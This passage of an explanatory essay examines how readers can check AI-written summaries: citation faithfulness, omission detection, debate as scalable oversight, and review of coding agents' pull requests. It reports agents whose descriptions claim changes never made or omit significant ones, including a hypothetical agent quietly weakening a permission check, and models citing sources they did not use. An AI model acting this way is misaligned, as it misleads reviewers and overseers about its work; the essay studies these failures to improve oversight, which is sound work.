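Checking a random sample of unflagged claims can reveal errors the checker missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses such samples to estimate, at a stated confidence level, the most that a filter could have wrongly excluded. A single summary has too few claims for this to work well. If the checker flags six of 40 claims and one error remains among the other 34, four random checks will find it only 12% of the time. But a company that uses the same checker on hundreds of summaries can pool the results, and 59 checks that find no errors would show with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of unflagged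 claims are wrong. This holds only if the human verdicts are right and nobody adjusts the checker after seeing them.

### Correct and faithful citations

The sampling arithmetic is the same however the system produced the claims. But ten clean checks are consistent with a high error rate, and most readers don't pick claims at random. If readers are more confident than the arithmetic justifies, it is presumably because they think the system writes from its sources. The links seem to confirm this, but a link can lead to a supporting passage that the model never used.

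*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the passage supports the claim, and *faithful* if the model also used the passage to produce the claim. The paper gives the example of a model that already knows the capital of Germany. It may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that says the same, which the paper calls *post-rationalization*. The reader would see the same answer and citation if the model had taken the answer from the document. The paper adds that links from a separate search after the writing are unfaithful by design, although such a search can still find the passage that the model used.

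Researchers tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents, on questions from real Google searches. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. When the phrase appeared again in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

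The paper's test shows that the model will cite a document because it contains the right words, even if they appear without any context. This doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, because the model may still have taken its answer from the original document and added the altered one as a further citation. The documents with the highest rates were also on the right topic before they were altered, so citing them was less absurd than citing a random document.

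In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured more directly how often models answer from memory. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. They then asked the question again to see whether the model gave the false number from the passages or repeated the original from memory.

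| Model | Claims from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% |

The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. So readers can't use the presence of a citation to tell the two kinds of claim apart.

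The rates depend on how far the date was moved. For the 14-billion-parameter model, a change of two to five years gave a rate of 8.5%, and a change of more than a century gave 17.6%. Ignoring an absurd date is arguably sensible, so the lower figure may be closer to the rate for ordinary documents. All six models are small by current standards, and nobody knows whether the increase with size continues in the largest models.

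Abbas and colleagues also report that an entailment model could not identify which claims came from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the claim will pass a check for support. That is a good argument about ordinary documents, but their test doesn't demonstrate it. They had removed the original date from every passage, so the passage cited for a claim from memory never contained the claim's date. A careful reader would have noticed the mismatch, but the entailment model did not detect it.

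### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), Van Dort and Heuss looked for the process inside a model that produces citations. They asked Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then used *activation patching*, which means copying the model's internal activity at particular points from one run into the other. If the copy changes whether the model starts a citation or ends the sentence, the activity at that point helps determine which happens.

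The researchers found no single component that determines whether the model cites. An early layer of the network adds information to the name "Uganda" where it appears in the document, and the model then seems to match it with "Uganda" in the question. Many components in the middle layers add to the signal, and later ones turn it into a preference for citing. Disrupting one important component in the middle removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. Strengthening the components they had identified made the model supply over 90% of the citations it had missed.

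The model's representation of the answer was not a main influence on whether it cited. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may run in parallel to answering and depend largely on matching names. If so, the model would tend to cite a document about the right pump whether or not it had used that document for the claim. But they didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time.

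### What ContextCite measures

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, find the passages a model used by removing parts of the source and seeing what changes. The method works on a finished answer:

1. Split the source into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of the parts and calculate how likely the model would now be to write the same claim. Repeat this with other random selections.
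3. Convert each probability *p* to log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to predict with a simple formula.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which parts were present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero, because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences.
5. Use each part's weight as its score.

In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a source of 98 sentences, while removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 removals.

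Suppose the model writes "the pump failed twice in March" with probability 0.60 when the line about the two alarms is present and 0.02 when it is missing. The converted values are 0.4 and −3.9, so the line gets a weight of about 4.3, while a sentence about a valve gets roughly zero. ContextCite would therefore point to the line about the alarms, even though it doesn't support the claim. This helps the reader find errors because it shows what the model misread, whereas a search for supporting text might find nothing.

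Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this to help a model check its own answers. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was better at judging whether its answer was correct when given only the highest-scoring sentences than when given the whole source.

The method is less good at showing that a claim came from the model's memory. When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on claims from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it did no better than chance at telling claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from passages, although claims from memory should in principle get low scores for every passage. They think this is because removing a passage measures how much that passage raises the probability of a claim, not whether the claim came from it. A passage may make the model more certain of something it would have written anyway. Removing a passage may also change very little if other passages state the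 same fact.

ContextCite needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide, and it has to run the model again each time it removes text from the source. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes faster but somewhat less accurate approximations, such as using a smaller model to narrow down the candidates.

### Whether a spot-checker needs faithful links

A reader checking one claim doesn't need a faithful link, meaning one to the passage the model used to write the claim. A passage reporting that the pump failed twice supports that claim even if the model found the passage afterwards. People often write from memory and look up the reference later, and readers don't reject a correct footnote for that reason. A faithful link also doesn't guarantee support, since the model may well have used a line about alarms and misinterpreted it.

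The links also don't need to be faithful if the sample is truly random. If ten randomly chosen claims from a long summary are all supported, the 26% limit applies even if the system added every link after writing the summary.

The case for faithfulness is stronger when readers want to conclude more from their checks than the arithmetic allows. Suppose the manager checks the five claims easiest to compare with the report, such as the pump's type and its usual service interval. A model could get these right without reading the report, because they are the same for most pumps of that kind. A search would then find matching lines, and all five claims would pass. The manager might conclude that the model reads carefully, but the checks would give almost no evidence about claims where this pump differs from others, such as how often it failed in March. Five successes would be better evidence about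 the rest if the model had taken all its claims from the report.

Some evidence suggests that models rely more on memory when they already know the answer. Abbas and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the same questions without any passages. Where it could still produce the value, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% where it could not. Familiar facts are therefore the least useful for checking whether a model is using the source. Even for those facts, the model mostly followed the altered passages.

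Links added afterwards can also hide disagreement within the source. A summary might say the pump failed twice, as page 12 of the report does, when page 19 corrects this to once. A search for text that matches the claim will probably return page 12, which appears to support it. A model that had read both pages might still have cited the wrong one, but a search for the best match is biased towards text that agrees with the claim.

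Readers can't see whether a link is faithful, and detectors can't yet reliably identify the ones that aren't. The best signals that Abbas and colleagues tested performed well above chance, but at most 45% of the claims they flagged came from memory. Testing the whole system on a changed document is easier. The manager could edit a copy of the report to read "four confirmed failures" and ask for a new summary. If the new summary still reports two pump failures, the manager has a reason to distrust the unchecked claims too, even those with links that seem to support them.

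## What links do not show: omissions and missing context

The sixth premise is that a reader can notice what the summary leaves out. Suppose the AI system has corrected its mistake about the pump, and the linked passages now support all twenty claims in the summary of the inspection report. On page 17, the report warns that a valve next to the pump is cracked and recommends replacing it before summer. The summary doesn't mention the valve. A manager who opens all twenty links will find nothing wrong, because none of the linked passages mention the valve either.

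The cracked valve is an *omission*, something in the source that matters to the reader's purpose but is missing from the summary. Citation precision and recall are both 100% here because they count only what the summary contains. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) likewise explains that missing information "leaves no output span to inspect".

### Source coverage

*Source coverage* is the share of the source's important content that the summary's claims represent. If the inspection report contains ten facts that matter to the manager and the summary includes eight of them, coverage is 80%.

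A judge can measure citation precision with only the claims and the passages they cite. Measuring coverage requires someone to go through the whole source and decide what is important, which depends on the reader. The valve matters to a manager planning repairs but not to an accountant checking the inspector's invoice. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, therefore split the task of detecting omissions in medical summaries into two questions: whether a sentence in the patient's record belongs in the summary, and whether the summary covers it. Karkehabadi and colleagues study only the second question and leave the choice of facts to others.

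Experts often disagree about whether an omission matters. Lin and colleagues showed two clinicians 250 possible omissions that their software had found in AI summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71. The clinicians had not treated these patients, which may have made agreement harder.

### How often summaries leave things out

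The best measurements come from medicine. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors compare 450 AI-written notes, sentence by sentence, with the consultation transcripts. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined summaries of 100 emergency visits. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed ten physicians' written comments on 147 summaries from a tool built into their records system. Bedi and colleagues, whose system looks for both unsupported sentences and omissions, used GPT-5 to label these errors in five types of summary.

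| Study | Invented or unsupported content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Williams and colleagues (GPT-4) | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |
| Kahl and colleagues | 5 comments | 46 comments |
| Bedi and colleagues | 4–9% of summary sentences | 9–61% of source sentences |

The percentages from Asgari and colleagues understate the difference, because a transcript has many more sentences than a note. The doctors found 191 invented sentences and 1,712 omitted ones, or about 0.4 and 3.8 per note. Of these, 84 invented and 286 omitted sentences could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. An invented sentence was more likely to be serious than an omitted one, but serious omissions were more than three times as common. The 3.45% omission rate is a share of everything said in the consultation, so subtracting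 it from 100% doesn't give coverage, which would be a share of only the relevant part.

The 61% comes from the longest records that Bedi and colleagues used, which the AI model condensed to about a tenth of their length. If six in ten sentences are important and missing, no summary that short could include them all, even allowing for repetition in the records. The figure therefore reflects a broad definition of "important" as well as the summariser's failures. For short documents that the model condensed by less than half, the rates were 9% and 11%.

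The physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues commented on whatever they noticed, so their comments don't give error rates. The tool also used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could process only 8,192 tokens, so it sometimes left out entire notes. But it also left out some details from notes it had processed. One physician complained that a summary didn't mention the patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was in one of the summarised notes. Newer models still leave things out. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 25 summaries, and in 24 of them both clinicians confirmed at least one omission. Missing content was also the main reason Google's AI Overviews lost points in the audit of health questions.

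People leave things out too. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written notes have at least one error and four omissions on average, about as many omissions as they found in the AI notes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases, and one of its strengths in those cases was that it did not omit important information.

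The model's instructions greatly affect how much it omits. When Asgari and colleagues asked for more detail and for all important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, serious omissions in 25 notes fell from 24 to 10. When they had the model extract a list of facts before writing, serious omissions rose from 24 to 47 and serious inventions from 4 to 25. Systems that select their evidence first may have the same problem, since the summary can't include a fact that the selection step missed.

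### Exact quotations that mislead

An exact quotation can mislead by leaving out a qualifier, such as the condition that the seal lasts until June. A reader who opens the link and reads the whole paragraph will see the condition in about 25 seconds.

Even a complete, accurate quotation can mislead when its qualifier is on another page. Suppose page 9 of an inspection report says "the valve passed its pressure test", and page 17 says that a crack appeared after the test. The summary reports that the valve passed and quotes page 9. A program that searches for the quotation will find it, and a reader who opens the link will see a sentence that seems to settle the matter. The quotation misleads only because the summary omits page 17.

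The missing context can also concern the source itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of an AI answer that recommends a product on the strength of a review by a paid affiliate. The review supports the recommendation, so the citation passes, but the reader takes it for an independent opinion. Their proposed audit asks four questions about each source:

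- *Relationship:* Does the source have a tie to the subject of the question?
- *Adoption:* Does the answer adopt the source's claim?
- *Materiality:* Does the tie affect how a reader should interpret the claim?
- *Disclosure:* Does the answer adequately disclose the tie?

The answer has a material omission if the first three questions are answered yes and the last is answered no. Using a company's own specifications would pass if the answer makes their origin clear. If the evidence leaves any of the four questions open, the case stays unresolved, so a lack of evidence never counts as proof of independence.

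Zhou and colleagues tested their software on all 81 combinations of yes, no and unknown answers to the four questions, and it gave the intended result each time. This shows that the software applies the rule correctly, but not that people or models can answer the questions reliably. There is also no estimate yet of how often real answers hide such ties. The rule is very strict, leaving 65 of the 81 combinations unresolved even though one known answer is enough to rule out an omission in 50 of them.

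### Debates with verified quotes

Experiments on AI debate have tested how well people judge an argument when they can trust every quotation but can't read the source. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks one. Researchers proposed the method in 2018 to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In early experiments, it helped a judge with limited information classify images more accurately. But in 2022, short debates about reading-comprehension questions didn't make judges more accurate.

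*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short excerpts that software had confirmed were verbatim. For comparison, some judges questioned a single advocate, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Most of the debaters were people, many from a university debating team, but the researchers also tested GPT-4.

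A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used only AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The best debaters drafted 16 versions of each argument and used the one another model rated most persuasive. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

| Debaters | Judges | Correct after a debate | Correct with one advocate | Correct with no help |
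|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Verified quotations didn't prevent deception. Single human advocates for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, even though single advocates quoted slightly more of the story per round than two debaters did together. In 52% of the wrong verdicts with a single human advocate, the advocate was dishonest and the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. GPT-4 showed no such pattern in 2023, probably because it was bad at defending wrong answers. By 2024, choosing more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single advocate.

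When human judges in the 2024 experiment got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had made a weak case, usually by picking poor quotations. Khan and colleagues also found that an AI judge did better when it saw only the quotations than when it also saw the arguments, because the arguments helped the side that was wrong. This may be a reason to read a linked passage before rereading the claim, though the experiment didn't test that.

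Later results were less clear. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) kept the rule that judges should trust only verified quotations, but they also tested tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that forcing a single advocate to defend an answer it would not endorse can make the comparison unfair.

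In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about unfamiliar scientific topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and about half the judges started with a false belief. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, which is still not far above guessing, and didn't improve when they heard only one advocate. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

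*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge who hears only one advocate. The reader of a linked summary is in a similar but better position, because nobody has told the summariser to defend a falsehood and the reader can open the source. Even then, the reader can find an omission only by reading beyond the linked passages.

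### Finding what is missing

The simplest remedy is to highlight every part of the source that no claim cites. This takes almost no computing, but it leaves too much to read. If the twenty claims about the inspection report cite 800 of its 12,000 words, reading the other 11,200 takes about 47 minutes, compared with 50 for the whole report. Many of the highlighted lines would also be trivial or repeat something the summary already covers.

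Bedi and colleagues' system uses an AI model to score each source sentence for its importance and for how well the summary covers it, then highlights sentences that seem both important and missing. The researchers set the two cut-offs together so that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions should stay unhighlighted. When they instead set the importance cut-off first and then added an untested one for coverage, the share left unhighlighted rose to between 19% and 50%.

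The system found 89–92% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. In short documents it highlighted 26–29% of the source, but in long ones it had to highlight 62–72%. At that rate, the manager would need 31 to 36 minutes to read the highlighted text. Even then, the system missed at least one omission in 56–94% of the long documents.

The same researchers' small study of three clinicians is the most direct test of the sixth premise. The clinicians compared each summary with its source to find important content that the summary lacked. Without highlights, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With highlights, the clinicians or the system identified 79.0%, and a review still took about 11 minutes. However, the 79.0% includes every omission that the system highlighted, whether or not the clinician agreed. The clinicians themselves found only 60.3% with highlights, an increase that could be due to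 chance, and an automatic check found that the edited summaries improved by similar amounts with and without highlights. Even readers who search the source for omissions seem to miss many of them.

A short list is quicker to read than a highlighted document. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' PaperTrail extracts claims from the papers in advance and lists the ones the AI's text leaves out. Users found the extra information helpful but cluttered, and it didn't lead them to edit the AI's text more.

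To produce their list, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's record a doctor would include in the summary. For a new summary, the system takes the 100 highest-scoring sentences, has a language model check which ones the summary covers, and lists the rest. This takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents.

They compared it with asking a second model, GPT-5-mini, which sentences were important. The clinicians reviewed each method's top ten suggestions for 25 summaries.

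| | Learned from doctors' summaries | Second model judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions confirmed by at least one clinician, per summary | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions confirmed by both clinicians, per summary | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Reading time per omission confirmed by both | About 2 minutes | Over 8 minutes |

The reading times are rough estimates that assume 35 seconds per suggestion, the slower of the earlier timings for checking a claim against a span. The study didn't measure how many omissions either list missed, because that would have meant reading about 580 sentences for each patient. A system that learns from past summaries may also overlook unusual facts. If cracked valves have been rare at the plant, a model trained on its engineers' summaries might rank the warning low.

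Asking a second model to check for omissions can fail even when somebody has already decided which fact matters. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested several methods on 80 pairs of summaries, where one summary in each pair included a particular fact and the other left it out. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking a 14-billion-parameter model eight times whether the summary omitted anything scored 0.55.

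The researchers' own method changes the source instead. To test whether a summary mentions the cracked valve, it would replace "cracked valve" in the report with something like "worn gasket" and calculate how much less likely a model would be to write the same summary. The probability should fall sharply if the summary mentions the valve and hardly change if it doesn't. The method scored 0.76 to 0.83, but only about 0.6 after the researchers corrected for the effect of merely rewording the source. All the models were small, so current ones may do better.

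Models can also pick one side when they have all the evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave AI judges 150 claims with evidence on both sides and allowed them to answer "conflicting". A panel of three chose one side for 19% of the claims, and four individual models did so for 21–48%. When Xu asked two of the models separately whether the evidence was mixed, they answered that it was in about two thirds of the cases where they had chosen a side. A reader will therefore probably learn more by asking what counts against a claim than by asking whether it is true. The rates depend on the dataset's own labels for conflicting evidence, which Xu did not manage to verify independently.

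In a debate, a second model looks for the opposing evidence, but someone has to read the transcript. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, which takes nearly four minutes to read. Reading debates on all twenty claims in the summary would take the manager about 76 minutes, far longer than reading the report. But four minutes is reasonable for a single decision, such as whether to keep the pump running through the summer, and a model arguing for a shutdown would probably quote page 17.

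## Summaries linked to code changes and agent logs

Omissions are easier to detect in a summary of a code change than in a summary of a written report. A program can't easily tell which of a report's uncited sentences matter, so the summary can leave out something important without anyone noticing. For code, version control software records exactly which lines each change adds and removes, so a program can compare the full list with the summary's links to find lines the summary doesn't cite.

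Programmers call this list a *diff*. It consists of *hunks*, each a block of consecutive changed lines, usually shown with a few unchanged lines around it. GitHub is a website where developers store and discuss code. To propose a change there, someone opens a *pull request*, which combines the diff with a written description. Other developers review it and *merge* it into the program if they approve.

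Suppose the plant keeps its inspection reports in a small web application. This hunk changes who can open them:

```
@@ -41,3 +41,3 @@
     # Who may open an inspection report
-    if user.is_manager or user.id == report.author_id:
+    if user.is_logged_in:
         return True
```

The top line shows that the excerpt covers three lines starting at line 41, both before and after the change. The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. The change lets anybody with an account open a report, which only managers and the report's author could do before.

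Links into code easily satisfy the first premise, that the link opens the passage it names. Git, the software that records most code changes, gives every saved version an identifier, and a link that includes the identifier keeps opening the same lines. If the developer changes the code again after the AI writes the summary, the links still work, but the summary is out of date.

### From a diff to a linked list

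GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, wrote linked summaries of pull requests in a trial that ended in December 2023. A developer typed a marker into the pull request's description, and GPT-4 replaced it with text about the diff (GitHub Next, *Copilot for Pull Requests*). One marker produced a one-paragraph summary, and another a detailed list of changes with links to the relevant code. The developer could then correct the text. *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) studied 18,256 pull requests with descriptions partly written by AI. GitHub later released the feature as a product called "Pull request summaries".

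When a diff lists changes in file order, the reviewer has to work out which ones belong together. *How CodeRabbit Review reads a PR* (Xu, 2026) describes a tool that groups related blocks of code from different files into "cohorts" and attaches a summary to each range of lines. It puts the cohorts in order of dependency, for example the database first, then the code that uses it, then the buttons on the screen, and finally the tests. It also recognises code that has only moved, whereas an ordinary diff shows a moved block of 20 lines as 20 deletions and 20 additions.

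The post acknowledges that if the tool groups changes into the wrong cohorts, reviewers may spend more effort than they would on a plain diff. The post comes from the company that sells the tool, and it cites a benchmark of how many problems CodeRabbit's AI reviewer finds, but no test of whether people find more errors with the summaries.

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) designed a similar tool with the software company JetBrains and 17 practitioners, most of them software engineers. Reviewers read an overview, then a risk assessment of each file, then the change itself in *chunks*. A chunk is the smallest set of edits, possibly in several files, that can go into the program without breaking it or its tests. In the participants' sketch, each chunk links to the part of the user's request that it answers and to the agent's reasoning about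 it.

The team then showed an animated demonstration to people in an online survey. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses as AI-generated, leaving 43. Chunks got the best rating, 3.91 out of 5, and 63% of respondents expected the tool to reduce their overall effort. But about a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, and nobody used the prototype or looked for an error with it, so the study is better evidence of what developers want than of whether the tool would help them.

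### What changed, why, and with what effect

A description of a code change can make three kinds of claims, but a link to a hunk supports only one of them well. The claims in the table are invented examples about the permission hunk.

| Kind of claim | Example | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | "Replaces the manager check with a login check" | The hunk |
| Why | "Assistants need to open reports for their managers" | The original request, a discussion, or the agent's record of its work |
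| With what effect | "Assistants can now open reports, and nothing else changes" | Tests, or running the program |

A developer can compare the first claim with the hunk in seconds. Links from the other two claims would also open the right lines, but those lines don't show who asked for the change or which other parts of the program rely on the same check.

*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests and surveyed 64 developers. The developers particularly valued statements of purpose and explanations of the code because these preserve the reasons for a change. A summary limited to claims that a diff hunk can support would therefore leave out much of what developers find useful.

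A summary's claims about a change's effects matter most for finding bugs. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a reviewer can often comment on naming or readability from the diff alone, but finding functional defects requires understanding the whole change and how the program behaves. The paper cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved code.

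This weakens the fifth premise, that checked claims are informative about unchecked ones. A reviewer who checks five claims about what changed and finds them accurate learns that the summary describes the edits correctly, but very little about whether the edits work.

### Twelve hunks and five bullets

Suppose an AI agent adds a way to export inspection reports. Its pull request has 12 hunks, and the summary has five bullets with links.

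| Bullet | Linked hunks | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "Export" button to the report page | 1, 2 | What |
| Writes the report to a spreadsheet file | 3, 4 | What |
| Moves date formatting into a shared function so that exports match the screen | 5, 6 | What and why |
| Keeps recent reports in memory, which makes exports faster | 7 | What and effect |
| Adds a test that exports a report | 8 | What |

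The bullets describe these eight edits correctly, but none covers hunks 9 to 12. Hunk 9 corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, hunk 10 deletes an unused line, and hunk 11 updates a library's version number. Hunk 12 weakens the permission check, and a reviewer could open every link without seeing that change.

A program can find the four missing hunks without understanding any code. It compares the file and line numbers of each link with those of each hunk. A link to lines *a* to *b* touches a hunk at lines *c* to *d* of the same file if

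*a* ≤ *d* and *b* ≥ *c*

Any hunk that no link covers goes on a list. Here the links cover 8 of 12 hunks (67%), and the reviewer can read the other four in a minute or two.

The same subtraction is possible for prose, but the resulting list would be nearly as long as the source. A diff already omits whatever didn't change. Each hunk alters the program, so each is worth looking at, even if it turns out to be a spelling correction.

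For code, then, software can largely satisfy the sixth premise, that a reader can notice what the summary leaves out. There are a few ways this could go wrong:

- *A link may come with a useless description.* A sixth bullet that reads "various small fixes" and links to hunks 9 to 12 would raise coverage to 100%. An agent that must account for every hunk might well write one.
- *A hunk may contain more than one change.* Git combines edits that are only a few lines apart. If the permission check were just below the date formatting, the link to the formatting would cover both. Comparing individual changed lines instead of hunks would avoid this.
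- *Deleted lines have no position in the new file.* The program has to use the line numbers of the old version for them, or it will overlook an edit that only removes a safety check.
- *The diff doesn't show what should have changed but didn't.* If a second page of the application also needs the new date format and the agent forgot it, there is no hunk to list.

Reviewers may not read even a perfect list. At the company that He and colleagues followed, reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns that when a pull request mixes several tasks, reviewers are more likely to miss a critical change among the irrelevant ones. The permission check stands out in a list of four leftovers, but it might not in a list of 200.

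### How often descriptions and code disagree

Two studies of the same collection of pull requests by AI agents seem to conflict. One found that agents sometimes described changes they had never made, while the other found that the descriptions generally matched the code.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They scored each description from 0 to 1:

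Score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

*Scope* measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change. *File types* measures whether the file types it mentions, such as tests, are among those that changed. *Task type* measures whether the wording fits the kind of task, such as fixing a bug. The researchers classed a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 (1.7%). The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

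The true rate is probably higher. Two of the researchers read 600 of the pull requests. The score had flagged only 55% of the descriptions they judged misaligned, and 26% of its flags were false alarms. These rates are consistent with a sample containing 42 misaligned descriptions, 23 of which the score flagged. Applying the rates to the whole collection gives a very rough estimate of 2–5%, depending on how typical the sample was.

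The annotators also sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by type. In 45%, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code. In 22%, it left out significant changes, as the summary of the export feature does. Another 19% had generic or unfinished text. Some of the claimed changes may have been plans rather than false reports. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". This advice suggests that some agents wrote the description and then failed to do the work.

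If descriptions linked each claim to a hunk, software could detect many mismatches in the two largest groups. A claim with no matching hunk would indicate a change the agent never made, and a hunk with no claim would indicate an omission. The score Gong and colleagues used would almost certainly miss the permission change, because the description is a reasonable length, mentions a test that exists and reads as if it describes a new feature.

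Developers merged 28% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had eight of those merged, so the gap doesn't by itself show that reviewers notice when a description is wrong. Without Copilot, the counts imply that developers merged 62% of the flagged pull requests and about 83% of the others. A poor description evidently didn't stop most of the flagged non-Copilot changes, though reviewers may have fixed the descriptions or decided that the code was good anyway.

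*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) is more reassuring. It compares 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. The researchers used a language model to turn each description and each diff into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the two lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. The median similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, so they concluded that agents' descriptions are generally consistent with the code.

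These scores are too coarse to show that. Three quarters of the agents' pull requests scored above 0.91, and the lowest score was 0.72. The study doesn't report how a description scores when paired with the wrong diff, so the high scores may mostly reflect that both texts are about programming. When Gong and colleagues tried a similar method with a different model, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the validation sample were correct.

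Merged pull requests are also the more successful ones, and developers never merged 291 of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged. The two studies are therefore compatible. Most descriptions are about the right change and a few are badly wrong, but neither study's method could reliably detect a single line that the description didn't mention.

### Reviewing with the agent's record of work

Claims about why a coding agent made a change need evidence from outside the diff. Some of that evidence is in the agent's *trajectory*, a record of the user's request, the agent's messages, the commands it ran and their output. In the export example, the trajectory might show that the new test failed because the test user wasn't a manager, and that the test passed after the agent replaced the permission check. A reviewer who saw those steps would know which hunk to read.

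*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such records help reviewers find problems. The reviewers were AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They reviewed code from three AI models that had each attempted the same 113 programming tasks. To establish what was wrong with each attempt, a model compared it with the task's reference solution and wrote review comments, 882 in total. A similar procedure, tried on 100 human-written pull requests, recovered 81% of human reviewers' comments.

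| What the reviewer had besides the code | Share of all problems found | Share of problems behind failed tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Only the diff | 23% | 23% |
| The full record | 26% | Not reported |
| Only the messages from the record | 29% | 31% |
| A map of questions linked to the record | 30% | 40% |

To make the map, the reviewer reads the record before the code and writes down facts and questions, each linked to the event behind it. For each priority question, the reviewer also notes a place in the code and a check to run. In one task, the coding agent wrote that its new way of converting data would still follow developers' custom rules. A reviewer with access to the record tested this and found that the new code ignored those rules. The agent's unsupported claim about the code's effect was useful because it gave the reviewer something to test.

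Access to the full record helped the AI reviewers less, probably because they didn't read most of it. Their reading commands returned only about 10% of the text, which suggests that even AI reviewers need a guide to a long log. For one of the three coding models, they found slightly fewer problems with the full record than with the diff alone.

Part of the gain may come from the task description. Reviewers with the record of the work could find it there, but reviewers with only the diff didn't receive it, and some problems are obvious only to somebody who knows what the code is supposed to do. A fairer comparison would have given every reviewer the task description.

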